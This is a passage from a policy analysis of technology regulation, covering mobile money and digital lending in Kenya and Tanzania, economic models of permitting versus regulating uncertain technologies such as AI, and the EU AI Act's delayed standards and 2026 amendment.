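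People also had little reason to leave a network that nearly everyone they knew used. An M-Pesa customer could send money to someone on Airtel, but the recipient might pay up to two and a half times as much to withdraw it as an M-Pesa user would. Officials were discussing links between the networks as early as 2011, and the 2014 regulations required these links. Safaricom resisted, and ordinary transfers between accounts on different networks began only in 2018, 11 years after M-Pesa's launch. In 2023 Airtel's chief executive complained that smartphone users still could not send money to other networks through their app, though they now can.

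In 2025, Sommer and colleagues still wanted agents to be able to serve every network. They also recommended separating mobile money services from phone companies. Safaricom lost about seven percentage points of market share between 2019 and 2024, which suggests that linking the networks helped rivals a little, though other changes may have contributed.

Banks and small financial companies also depended on phone companies to reach customers with basic phones. They used USSD, a system of text menus that works without the internet. CGAP's *Competition & Mobile Financial Services* describes a 2014 audit that found prices for this access ranging from 1 to 10 shillings. Most banks paid much less than other companies. Equity Bank said it sought its own phone licence mainly because it had trouble getting USSD access.

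Customers' payment records gave the phone companies another advantage, because lenders could use them to judge who would repay a loan. In Kenya, customers who downloaded their own records had to accept terms that barred them from sharing them without the mobile money company's consent. CGAP compares this to a bank forbidding a customer to show a bank statement to a mortgage lender. It concludes that test-and-learn can start to harm competition and customers once a market matures, unless regulators supervise more actively and act against abuses.

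The Competition Authority found hidden prices easier to address. In 2015 customers still could not see a loan's cost on their phones before accepting it. The authority introduced rules in October 2016 requiring companies to show prices first, and Upadhyaya and colleagues report that customers became better informed about the cost of credit.

### Why Tanzania kept several operators

Tanzania also let phone companies offer mobile money under letters, but none of them came to dominate the market. The table uses market shares from Walcott (2022), in *Digital Technologies for Financial Inclusion*, and from Sommer and colleagues. The last column shows a standard measure of market concentration, the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share, so a monopoly scores 10,000.

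| | Largest | Second | Third | Others | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanzania, 2016 | 42% | 31% | 24% | 3% | 3,310 |
| Tanzania, 2020 | 39% | 30% | 20% | 11% | 2,880 |
| Kenya, 2024 | 92.3% | 7.6% | 0.1% | – | 8,577 |

Tanzanian companies had also begun linking their services by 2015, about three years before Kenya's did. According to CGAP, the Bank of Tanzania made clear that it wanted links but left the terms and timing to the industry.

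Sommer and colleagues credit closer supervision, describing Tanzania's approach as "test-and-learn" and Kenya's as "wait-and-see". These labels overstate the difference for payments, because both central banks set conditions before launch and monitored the services afterwards. Tanzania's letters were more detailed, but none of their known terms would have stopped one company from pulling ahead.

The companies' incentives differed much more. In 2016, networks other than Vodacom's held 58% of Tanzania's mobile money market, so linking the services gave Vodacom's customers many more people to pay. In Kenya, only about 1% of the market was outside M-Pesa in 2019. Safaricom had almost nothing to gain from linking its service to others, and doing so risked making its rivals more attractive. The Bank of Tanzania could rely on encouragement because the largest company stood to benefit too.

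This difference probably goes back to the phone markets. Safaricom was already Kenya's dominant phone company in 2007, though its 78% share in 2010 may overstate that earlier strength because some customers may have joined for M-Pesa. Timing also helped Tanzania, where four phone companies had opened services before many people used mobile money. In Kenya, M-Pesa had millions of customers before it faced a serious rival.

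Strict early rules don't always prevent one firm from dominating either, as MTN's position in Ghana shows. An early rule on competition might have worked better. Kenya's central bank could have banned exclusive agents in mid-2007, when M-Pesa had only 577 agents. But Safaricom might then have spent less on recruiting agents, because its rivals could have used them at once. Ghana's banks were reluctant to invest for a similar reason when they had to share customers. Neither Kenya nor Tanzania tried such an early rule, so its effect is unknown.

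### Loans by phone

In 2012 Safaricom and the Commercial Bank of Africa launched M-Shwari, a bank account that customers could open and use by phone. When a customer asked for a loan, a computer program calculated a credit score from data that included the customer's airtime purchases and mobile money transactions, and decided whether to lend. Another bank, KCB, started a similar service with Safaricom.

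Companies such as Tala and Branch then offered loans through smartphone apps. In 2019 Safaricom and the two banks added Fuliza, an overdraft that covers a payment when an M-Pesa balance is too low. By the first half of 2022, Kenyans were borrowing 1.6 billion shillings (about $13.5 million) a day through Fuliza.

The rules that had made M-Pesa safe did little for borrowers. A trust account protects money that customers have placed with a company, but the dangers for borrowers are high prices, harsh collection and misuse of personal data. The app lenders took no deposits, so they did not need the central bank's permission. The central bank supervised the banks and was good at checking that they were financially sound, but it paid less attention to how they treated customers.

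Phone loans were expensive. In 2021 they cost about 49% a year on KCB's service and 91% on M-Shwari, compared with 180% at Tala and Branch and 442% at an app called KopaCash. In 2016 Parliament had capped bank interest at four percentage points above the central bank's rate. M-Shwari's owners successfully argued in court that the cap did not apply to them because they charged "fees" rather than interest. Parliament later repealed the cap.

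Many borrowers could not repay. In a 2021 national survey, the default rate was highest, at 50.9%, among people with mobile loans from banks, which the central bank already supervised. Among app borrowers it was 46.3%. Sommer and colleagues compare these rates with 30.8% at microfinance lenders and 22.1% at ordinary banks.

In 2019 Kenya had 2.2 million digital loans in default, half of them for less than $10. Even a default that small could cut a person off from other lenders for a long time, because lenders often reported missed payments to credit bureaus. They often did not report loans repaid on time, so years of careful repayment did not help a borrower get a cheaper loan. The central bank barred the app lenders from reporting to the bureaus in 2020, but by the end of 2024 the records still showed nearly 14 million people in default on digital loans.

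Some lenders shamed borrowers into paying by naming them on social media or phoning their relatives and friends, and some sent false notices of lawsuits. The government flagged 40 digital lenders for harsh collection in 2023. Audits found that many apps tracked borrowers' behaviour and passed the data to other companies without consent. Nobody seems to have counted how many people these practices harmed, so the harm is much harder to measure than defaults.

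Broader figures are hard to attribute to phone loans. In a 2019 survey that covered loans of every kind, 51% of respondents had sold possessions, borrowed or spent less on food to repay a loan. Sommer and colleagues note that the share of adults in good financial health fell from 39% in 2016 to 18.3% in 2024, as digital finance spread, but the pandemic came during that period and hurt many people who had never taken a digital loan. Upadhyaya and colleagues stress that demand for digital loans was strong, since many borrowers had long been shut out of the banks.

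Sommer and colleagues' term "wait-and-see" fits the app lenders much better than M-Pesa. Safaricom had to meet conditions and send the central bank monthly figures, but the app lenders did not, so their record is stronger evidence against leaving a market unsupervised than against test-and-learn. The bank loans count more against test-and-learn, because the central bank was already supervising the banks that made them.

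### A law that left out the largest lenders

Parliament passed the Central Bank of Kenya (Amendment) Act in December 2021, nine years after M-Shwari's launch, and the central bank issued detailed regulations in March 2022. Digital lenders now needed a licence, but the law was aimed at companies that the central bank did not already supervise, so it did not cover M-Shwari, KCB M-Pesa or Fuliza. According to estimates that Upadhyaya and colleagues cite, Safaricom and its partner banks had more than 80% of the market. The Competition Authority had pointed out their dominance while Parliament was considering the bill.

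Licensing was also slow. By March 2024 the central bank had approved 51 of 480 applicants, and the others could keep lending while they waited. Some lenders with especially bad data practices left the market. Google stopped loan apps from reading borrowers' contacts, which made it harder for lenders to harass borrowers' friends. It also removed from its Kenyan app store lenders that had not applied for a licence.

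Further changes followed the 2022 election, in which William Ruto campaigned against expensive credit and blacklisting. Soon after Ruto became president in September, Safaricom and its partners halved Fuliza's daily charge on loans below 1,000 shillings (about $8.50). In November the central bank told banks to offer discounts of at least 50% on overdue mobile loans, saying this would let more than 4.2 million people repair their credit records. These changes affected the large lenders that the law had not covered, but they did not set general rules on prices or the treatment of borrowers.

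Upadhyaya and colleagues interviewed 31 people, including bankers, lenders and regulators, to explain why the law left out the largest lenders. They attribute the omission partly to structural power, the influence a company has, even without lobbying, because the government depends on it. Banks paid 24% to 36% of Kenya's corporate tax each year from 2019 to 2022, and Safaricom paid about 10%. The government also uses M-Pesa for welfare payments, public services and its own loan scheme, the Hustler Fund.

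Upadhyaya and colleagues found no sign that Safaricom or the banks had lobbied over the act. Safaricom suggested a few changes, but Parliament did not adopt them. The app lenders lobbied openly, using a study they had commissioned from the consultancy PwC, and persuaded Parliament to drop a requirement to hold capital. The researchers therefore conclude that this was not a case of regulatory capture.

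The explanation from Upadhyaya and colleagues is plausible but hard to test. They could not get interviews with Safaricom or the central bank, so they might have missed private pressure. A simpler reason may also have played a large part, which is that officials and newspapers blamed "rogue lenders" outside the central bank's control, and legislators wrote a law to regulate those lenders. Upadhyaya and colleagues describe this too, along with the government's enthusiasm for digital finance. The government also owns 35% of Safaricom, which gives it a direct interest in the company's profits.

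The evidence for outright regulatory capture is weak. Kenya's banks failed to stop M-Pesa in 2008, and Safaricom later lost on exclusive agents and, eventually, on links between networks. But the 2021 law suited the largest lenders, and the absence of lobbying did not leave people who had borrowed through M-Shwari any better protected.

### Interest on trust accounts in Tanzania

Tanzania had more success with a late rule on a different problem. In 2014 it instructed phone companies to use the interest on trust accounts to benefit customers. It was the first country to require this, and Ethiopia, Ghana, Liberia, Malawi and Rwanda later did the same.

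The central bank did not say how companies should divide the money. Tigo and Airtel paid customers according to their average daily balance, which rewarded saving, while Vodacom paid them according to how often they used the service. Walcott used this difference and national surveys from 2014–15 and 2018–19 to study whether rewarding balances led people to save more. The first survey included 587 households that used mobile money.

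| Households saving through mobile money | 2014–15 | 2018–19 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a Tigo or Airtel customer | 37% | 31% | −6 points |
| Used only other companies | 36% | 20% | −16 points |

The difference between the two changes is 10 percentage points, or 11 after Walcott adjusts for household characteristics and location. Walcott calls this an increase in the probability of saving, but saving through mobile money fell in both groups, and the reward seems to have made the fall smaller.

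The result also calls for caution because more than half of the households gave their first interview after interest payments had begun, and about a third changed companies or stopped using mobile money before the second. When Walcott looked only at households that appeared in both surveys, the result was similar in size but only marginally significant. Walcott also compared one way of sharing interest with other arrangements, mainly Vodacom's, so the comparison cannot show the overall effect of the 2014 rule.

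The study is more reassuring about the main objection to the rule, the warning from Tanzania's banks that people would move their savings out of banks if mobile money paid interest. The share of Tigo and Airtel households with a bank account was 38% in both surveys, and Walcott found no sign that the reward led people to close their accounts. The surveys did not record how much money people kept in each place, so people may still have moved some of it.

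The rule succeeded in a more basic way, because customers started to receive interest that phone companies had kept from them for six years. The companies could comply without changing how the service worked, and customers did not have to do anything. The earlier interest was still available because the central bank had barred companies from spending it without permission.

### Which protections could wait

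Regulators in both countries added several protections long after millions of people had started using the services.

| Protection | Service began | Protection began | What remained afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest benefits customers (Tanzania) | 2008 | 2014 | Little lasting harm, since the interest was still in the accounts |
| Agents can serve rival companies (Kenya) | 2007 | 2014 | Safaricom still had almost 99% of the market in 2019 |
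| Prices shown before a transaction (Kenya) | 2007 | 2016 | Customers knew the price, but loans stayed expensive |
| Direct transfers between networks (Kenya) | 2007 | 2018 | Safaricom still had 92.3% of the market in 2024 |
| Licences for digital lenders (Kenya) | After 2012 | 2022 | Millions of bad credit records, and the largest lenders outside the law |

Requirements to show a price or pay out interest were easy to add late, because companies only had to change a screen or make a payment. The competition rules were also workable and benefited customers, but they came after Safaricom had built its lead and barely reduced it. Delay did the most harm in lending. The central bank could make lenders discount old debts and could limit blacklisting, but it could not undo the harm to people who had already skipped meals to repay a loan or been humiliated in front of relatives.

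Postponing the requirement to hold customers' money in trust would have been especially risky. Kenya and Tanzania both imposed it before launch. If an operator had spent years lending out customers' balances and lost some of the money, a new rule could not have replaced it, and the government would have had to cover the shortfall or let millions of customers bear the loss.

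## Economic models of when to permit and when to regulate

Kenya's rule on showing prices still helped customers although it came late, but a late rule on trust accounts might have come after the money it was meant to protect was gone. Economists explain this difference with option value, the extra value of a decision that leaves room to change course later. Waiting has option value if new information might change the decision and the decision would be hard to undo. Otherwise, waiting only postpones the benefits.

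The choice of when to permit a technology and when to regulate it then depends heavily on where information about its dangers comes from. In learning by waiting, tests and research reveal the dangers over time, however few people use the technology. In learning by doing, people discover the dangers through use, so they learn more as use spreads. Kenya's central bank relied on both, with technical tests before M-Pesa's launch and monitoring of customers afterwards.

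Economists have published several models of this choice since 2023. They had AI in mind, but most of the mathematics would apply to any technology whose harms are uncertain.

### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) models an economy of many sectors, each using an old technology. A new technology improves faster but may turn out to have many harmful uses, an outcome they call a disaster. In a disaster, every sector using the new technology suffers damage at least as large as what the technology produces. Those sectors would then want to go back to the old technology, but some can't. The damage grows in proportion to the new technology's quality, because a more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it.

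In the model, nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. Each year without one lowers the chance that one will ever come, and the chance falls at the same rate however many sectors have adopted the technology. In the main numerical example, the chance starts at 20%, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. Under the model's formula, the chance would fall to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40.

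A sector should switch once its extra output this year is worth more than the expected loss from getting stuck. That loss is the chance that the disaster arrives this year, times the chance that the sector can't switch back, times everything it would lose in later years. Sectors differ in how much damage they would suffer, so there is a threshold, L. Sectors with potential damage below L should adopt now, and the others should wait:

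(L − α)/(ρ − gN) = (α − e^−q)/(μλη) − e^−q/(ρ − gO)

- L and α are both measured per unit of the new technology's quality. L is the damage threshold, and α is the output that a sector gets from the technology.
- q is the quality gap, the logarithm of the new technology's quality divided by the old one's. So e^−q is the old technology's quality as a fraction of the new one's.
- ρ is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future output loses value compared with present output.
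- gN and gO are the yearly growth rates of the new and old technologies.
- μ is the current probability that there will be a disaster.
- λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if there is going to be one.
- η is irreversibility, the probability that a sector using the new technology when disaster strikes can't switch back.

Suppose α = 1 and e^−q = 0.8, so the new technology produces 1 unit where the old one produces 0.8. Let ρ = 0.05, gN = 0.03, gO = 0.02, and μ = λ = 0.1. The last term of the equation is then 0.8/0.03, or 26.67, at any level of irreversibility. Multiplying the right-hand side by ρ − gN, which is 0.02, and adding α gives L.

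| Irreversibility (η) | (α − e^−q)/(μλη) | After subtracting 26.67 | Times 0.02 | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2/0.0025 = 80 | 53.33 | 1.07 | 2.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.2/0.005 = 40 | 13.33 | 0.27 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 0.2/0.0075 = 26.67 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

In their example, Acemoglu and Lensman spread potential damage evenly between 1 and 5. About 27% of sectors should then adopt the new technology if irreversibility is 0.25, and 7% if it is 0.5. None should at 0.75, even though the new technology is already 25% more productive than the old one.

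The equation also shows why adoption should be gradual. The probabilities μ, λ and η appear only as a product, so halving the chance of disaster has the same effect as halving irreversibility. At an irreversibility of 0.5, about seven and a half years without a disaster would cut μ from 0.1 to 0.05 and raise L from 1.27 to at least 2.07. The quality gap widens meanwhile, which raises L further. So more sectors adopt the technology each year, starting with those that have the least to lose.

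In their main example, Acemoglu and Lensman find that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts. They set the chance of disaster at 20%, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser harms. They also assume, without offering evidence, that half of sectors would get stuck with the new technology.

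In the model, a faster-growing technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. Its potential damage also grows faster, and when future benefits are very large, the loss from a short delay is small by comparison. In the worked example, raising gN from 0.03 to 0.04 lowers L from 1.27 to 1.13 at an irreversibility of 0.5.

This result depends heavily on the assumptions about damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that it reverses in sectors where damage would be smaller than output, so that faster growth should mean faster adoption. They found the same in an appendix to the working paper (2023), where damage stays fixed as the technology improves. The case for extra caution about fast-improving technologies therefore applies only to large harms that grow with capability.

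Without regulation, companies in this model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A single tax on all sectors would slow adoption everywhere, but the sectors most dangerous to the public might still adopt first. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting low-damage sectors adopt freely and barring the others until a set date. They call this a regulatory sandbox, although it covers whole sectors rather than selected firms. Such a rule applies early and is very strict for dangerous uses, but leaves other uses unregulated.

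### Learning by doing

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) presents a two-period model in which people can learn about a technology's harms only by using it. The chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that adopts the technology, so it ranges from zero with no adoption to certainty with full adoption.

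Suppose that a technology brings benefits of 10 per period, does 50 of harm per period if it is harmful, and has a 25% chance of being harmful. Adopting it everywhere loses 2.5 on average in the first period. But the regulator then knows whether it is safe, and keeps it only if it is. Discounting the second period by a tenth, that is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 10, or 6.75, so adoption is worth 4.25 overall. Without learning, adoption would make sense only if the chance of harm were below 20%. Learning raises that limit to 32%. (Gans's manuscript has a minus sign in the formula for this limit where his own derivation gives a plus, which would put it at 46%.)

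That calculation assumes that the regulator can withdraw the technology. Gans also works out what happens if it can't, and compares both kinds of learning with the case where nobody learns anything. In the table, a technology "looks worthwhile" if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm.

| Effect of learning on first-period adoption | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption can't be reversed |
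|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Faster | Slower if the technology looks worthwhile; faster if it looks slightly harmful |
| Learning by waiting | No change | Slower if the technology looks worthwhile; otherwise no change |

A partial trial can be the best choice when adoption is irreversible. In Gans's model, with the same benefit and harm but a 20% chance that the harm occurs, never adopting and adopting everywhere at once are both worth zero. Starting with half the economy and expanding if no harm appears is worth 1.8.

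Gans accepts that laboratory tests work well for drugs and building materials, but doubts that they can show how people will change their behaviour. A social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but have broad effects once millions use it. Acemoglu and Lensman instead assume that people can recognise many misuses without wide adoption, though they name learning from early use as a subject for future work. Each assumption is plausible for some harms, so a regulator may need to wait on one danger and run a trial for another.

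Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, focus on small trials. In their model, a developer can first release an algorithm to a limited number of users. The chance of learning about its harms rises quickly with the first users and then more slowly. Suppose the chance is proportional to the square root of the number of users, and a test on 100,000 people is certain to produce useful information. A test on 1,000 people would then have a 10% chance of producing it, and a test on 25,000 people would have a 50% chance.

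An unregulated developer would test its algorithm on too many users, because it bears little of the harm to other people and is more optimistic about the risk than the regulator. Making the developer pay for any harm afterwards would solve the problem if it judged the risk as the regulator does. But an optimistic developer expects to pay almost nothing, and one with limited funds can't pay for a catastrophe. The regulator could instead tax the expected harm, adjusting for the developer's optimism, but it can't see what the developer believes, and developers could pay less by pretending to be more worried than they are. Guerreiro and colleagues find that the regulator can get the best possible result in their model without knowing the developer's beliefs, by capping the number of test users and then deciding whether to approve or withdraw the algorithm.

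*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) is much more favourable to liability, meaning payment for harm after it happens. It uses a different model, in which two competing technologies may each be harmful and people learn about the harm through use. Gans finds that liability often works better than bans because companies take possible harm into account while continued adoption produces information. Gans disagrees with Guerreiro and colleagues mainly because they make different assumptions about companies. Liability works if companies judge the risk well and can pay for the damage.

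Small changes in a model can reverse its policy implications. In an earlier version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) concluded that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing was enough, and favoured testing combined with liability where tests were cheap. Their latest version oversimplifies irreversible release by giving the second period no weight, so tests have no value and the regulator just permits or forbids. An irreversible trial on some people can still help a regulator decide about everyone else, as the half-scale trial in Gans's model shows.

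### A worked example with two periods

A regulator may miss the harm, or find it too late to undo most of it. The following example, with invented numbers, includes both problems. A new technology brings benefits of 10 per period at full scale. It has a 10% chance of being harmful, in which case it does 500 of harm in total at full scale and proportionately less at a smaller scale. If the regulator detects the harm after the first period, it stops the technology, but 90% of the harm from the first period's use remains. If it detects nothing, the technology runs at full scale in the second period. The alternative is a strict rule that allows only safe uses and is worth 4 in total. There is no discounting.

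Suppose first that the government permits full use at once and that the regulator would detect a harm 95% of the time.

1. The first-period benefit is 10. There is a 9.5% chance (0.1 × 0.95) that the regulator stops the technology, so the expected second-period benefit is 0.905 × 10 = 9.05. The benefits total 19.05.
2. The harm is 450 if the regulator detects it and 500 if not. Expected harm is 0.1 × (0.95 × 450 + 0.05 × 500) = 45.25.
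3. Full permission is worth 19.05 − 45.25, or about −26.

Now suppose that the government caps the first period at a tenth of full scale.

1. The first-period benefit is 1 and the expected second-period benefit is again 9.05, for a total of 10.05.
2. If the regulator detects the harm, only 45 remains (0.9 × 50). If it doesn't, the technology expands and does the full 500. Expected harm is 0.1 × (0.95 × 45 + 0.05 × 500) = 6.78.
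3. The capped approach is worth 10.05 − 6.78, or about +3.

With the same cap but only 30% detection, the benefits are 1 + 0.97 × 10 = 10.7. Expected harm is 0.1 × (0.3 × 45 + 0.7 × 500) = 36.35, so the total is about −26 again.

| Policy | Detection | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | – | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Full permission | 95% | 19.05 | 45.25 | −26.2 |
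| Capped first period | 95% | 10.05 | 6.78 | 3.3 |
| Capped first period | 30% | 10.70 | 36.35 | −25.7 |

Option value explains most of these differences. If the regulator could never detect a harm, full permission would be worth −30 and the capped approach −39. Detecting it 95% of the time adds about 42 to the value of the capped approach but only about 4 to the value of full permission, because under full permission most of the harm is permanent by the time it is detected. Even so, the strict rule is slightly better than the cap unless the regulator detects the harm more than about 97% of the time.

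With 30% detection, a careful regulator would not lift the cap after a quiet first period. The chance of harm would fall only from 10% to about 7%, and expanding to full scale makes sense only if it is below 2%, because the benefit is 10 and the harm is 500. With 95% detection, a quiet first period would lower the chance of harm to about 0.6%. The heavy loss in the last row therefore comes from expanding on weak evidence. Keeping the cap for both periods would lose only about 3, though the strict rule would still be better.

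The ranking reverses if most of the harm can be undone. If only 10% of it remains after detection, instead of 90%, full permission with 95% detection is worth about 12, compared with 7 for the capped approach and 4 for the strict rule. This is roughly the argument for letting a payment service grow quickly if its customers' money is safe in trust.

The best size for the cap depends on whether learning comes from waiting or from doing. With learning by waiting, detection could stay at 95% however few people use the technology. In that case a smaller cap is better, and one at a twentieth of full scale is worth 4.9, more than the strict rule. With learning by doing, a smaller trial would reveal less, and below some size it would no longer be worth running.

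### When the company knows more than the regulator

In practice a company decides how far to take its technology, and it usually knows more about the dangers than the regulator does. Suppose the company in the example receives all of the benefit but bears only a tenth of the harm. It would want to expand as long as the chance of harm was below 20%, but expansion would benefit society only if the chance was below 2%. A regulator that sees the company expanding can't tell whether the company thinks the chance is 1% or 15%.

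Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, call the second case weak optimism, meaning that the company is confident enough to continue but society, with the same information, would stop. They look for the policy with the best worst-case result when the regulator has no idea what the company may learn. The policy they find resembles a regulatory sandbox. The company pays a fixed fee to enter and can then develop the technology up to a hard limit at no further charge. The regulator sets the limit at the scale that would be best for the company and society combined, given what both believe at the start. The fee equals the company's expected gain from reaching that limit.

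The argument assumes that the company always wants to go at least as far as society does. If it stops before the limit, it must have learned something bad enough that society would want it to stop too. That inference would fail under a tax on each further step, because the company might stop to save money when continuing was in everyone's interest. At the limit, the regulator can't tell whether the company is strongly or weakly optimistic, so it stops the company either way. This will sometimes block a technology that the company rightly believes is safe. Koh and Sanguanmoo accept this because the losses under a steady tax with no limit can be extremely large. In the worst case, the absence of bad news keeps the company just confident enough to take each further step.

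A fixed limit makes sense only while the regulator learns nothing. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore let both the regulator and the company learn, from waiting as well as from scaling up the technology. They propose an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company can scale up in each period but lets it go slower. To set the cap, the regulator works out how fast it would scale the technology if it were in charge, using only its own evidence and allowing for the fact that scaling can't be undone. Reassuring evidence raises the next period's cap, while bad news leaves it unchanged.

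The cap works even if the company knows much more than the regulator, because of how the company's interests differ from society's. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the company gains more from success than society does, or suffers less from failure, so with the same evidence it would never be more cautious than society. If it stays below the cap, it must know something that makes caution worthwhile, and society benefits from that caution too. If it goes up to the cap, the result is on average what the regulator would have achieved alone. The company's private knowledge can therefore improve on the regulator's plan but can't make the result worse, and the regulator never has to ask what the company knows.

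They also prove that, among policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one that a regulator would have no reason to abandon later, so the regulator does not have to commit to it in advance. Slowing down can also give people time to develop defences against the harm, a benefit separate from learning.

But the guarantee depends on the quality of the regulator's evidence. A regulator that detects only 30% of harms should raise the cap very slowly, and may do better with a strict rule. The cap also has to limit whatever causes the harm. Kenya's central bank capped the size of M-Pesa transfers but not the number of customers, so the service could still become too big to close.

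### Real regulators, rivals and lobbying

Each of these models has a single regulator that wants what is best for society and can enforce its decisions. The two-period example shows roughly how much these assumptions matter.

If the company secretly operates at 30% of full scale when the cap is 10%, the value of the capped approach with 95% detection falls from about +3 to −3. The regulator therefore needs a reliable way to measure scale. For AI, Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest the computation used to train a model as one possible measure.

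Lobbying is a bigger problem for a cap that moves with evidence, because a company can gain by influencing the evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the company can't tamper with the regulator's information. But a company that supplies most of the data might hide early signs of harm. If that cut detection from 95% to 30% without the regulator noticing, the regulator would see no sign of harm in the first period, conclude that the technology was almost certainly safe, and lift the cap. The expected result would be the loss of 26. The proof that a regulator would stick to the speed limit doesn't rule this out, and it also doesn't cover pressure from an industry that has gained customers and political allies. It only shows that the regulator wouldn't change its own mind. Guerreiro and colleagues name regulatory capture as a significant risk but do not model it.

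Rival jurisdictions can also undermine a cap. If the harm crosses borders and a neighbouring country has already permitted full use, a country that keeps the strict rule gives up most of the benefits and is still exposed to the neighbour's mistakes. Each government then has a reason to permit the technology, even if they would all be better off restricting it together. Guerreiro and colleagues consider international cooperation essential in such cases. If the harm stays within one country, however, other countries can learn from that country's experience. Tanzania, for example, learned from Kenya's experience with M-Pesa while it waited.

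The models also assume that technology is hard to reverse but rules are easy to change. The regulator in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model can adjust the cap every period, whereas Ghana took seven years to correct its mobile money rules and Nigeria took nine. If the cap in the example stayed in place through the second period despite 95% detection, the capped approach would be worth about −3 instead of +3. A government that expects to lift a cap slowly has less reason to choose one, and in this example it would do better with the strict rule.

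## The record of AI laws in Europe and the United States

The European Union corrected its AI Act much faster than Ghana or Nigeria corrected their mobile money rules. It amended the Act less than two years after the law came into force, and postponed many of its strictest duties six days before they were due to begin. The United States still has no federal law on the safety of the most capable AI models, but three states have passed laws that mainly require developers to disclose information.

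The AI Act is the leading example of a comprehensive AI law written early. It regulates some uses of AI strictly and leaves many others unregulated. Unlike Nigeria's mobile money framework, it doesn't reserve the market for one kind of company, so its problems come more from timing and strictness than from limits on who can enter the market.

### A law without its standards

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in 2021. The proposal banned a few practices and set strict duties for high-risk uses and lighter ones for some others. Regulating AI by its use left a gap for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, because the same model can write a poem or screen job applicants. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, added a chapter on these models during negotiations, according to the European Parliamentary Research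 Service's summary, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The EU published the final law in July 2024.

The slow negotiations helped, because if the EU had passed the original proposal within a year, it would have had to amend the law when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

The high-risk duties ran into a different problem. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a web page about the law, lists software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan among the high-risk uses. A company that sells CV-sorting software has to use suitable training data, for example, and make sure people can oversee the system. But the law leaves it to technical standards to specify how much testing for bias is enough. A company that follows an officially published standard is presumed to have met the matching duty. Without a standard, the company can still comply, but it has to work out its own method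 and may later have to defend it to a regulator.

In May 2023, more than a year before the law was final, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, two months after the duties for uses such as CV sorting were originally due to start, and the rest were still unfinished.

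The chapter on general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025, even though it was a late addition and the Commission had not requested standards for it by October 2026. Companies can instead follow a code of practice, which gives practical guidance but no presumption of compliance. The Commission could not fine developers under this chapter until August 2026, a year after the duties became binding.

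### The 2026 amendment

Late in 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, and Parliament and the Council agreed. Parliament voted for the amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, on 16 June 2026, according to its resolution, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). A footnote in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) dates the Council's decision to 29 June. EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, records the signature on 8 July, which is the regulation's official date. The regulation came into force on 27 July. The European Parliamentary Research Service gives 29 May as the date of adoption, which must be wrong because it is earlier than both Parliament's vote and the Council's decision.

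The table shows the timetable after the amendment.

| Start date | What applies | Effect of the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Eight bans, such as those on social scoring and on emotion recognition at work; a duty to train staff in AI | Weakened the training duty |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; most penalties | Kept the date |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules; fines for developers of general-purpose models | Kept the date |
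| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material | Added the ban |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 | Gave these systems four more months |
| 2 August 2027 | At least one AI sandbox in each member state | Postponed by 12 months |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | Postponed by 16 months |
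| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | Postponed by 12 months |

The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* is nearly right to conclude that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force. The exception is a rule that had required companies since February 2025 to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough to work with it. Now companies only have to take measures to support that understanding. The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that AI built into a product for convenience or efficiency doesn't count as high-risk just because the product is regulated.

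The new ban made the law stricter. Lawmakers explained in the amendment's preamble that "nudification" apps had spread since they passed the original Act. The ban covers systems designed to make such images. It also covers a general image generator if people can foreseeably and repeatedly use it to make them and its provider has not taken reasonable precautions, such as filtering requests. The EU watched a harm develop and then wrote a specific rule against it, as a regulator is supposed to do under test-and-learn. The ban started a little over two years after the original text, and the images harmed the people shown in them during that time.

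### Two readings of the delay

One reading is that the EU set its rules before anyone knew how to meet them. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the high-risk rules demanded too much from the start, and that the amendment allowed more time without fixing them. Lawmakers conceded part of this in the preamble, writing that late standards and slow preparations by national governments had made compliance more burdensome than they expected.

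The other reading is that the binding date worked. It made the missing standards urgent, and lawmakers could postpone it before any company had to comply without them. The law firm Pinsent Masons similarly says the delay is meant to give policymakers time to write standards, tools and guidelines. The amendment also passed quickly, in about eight months.

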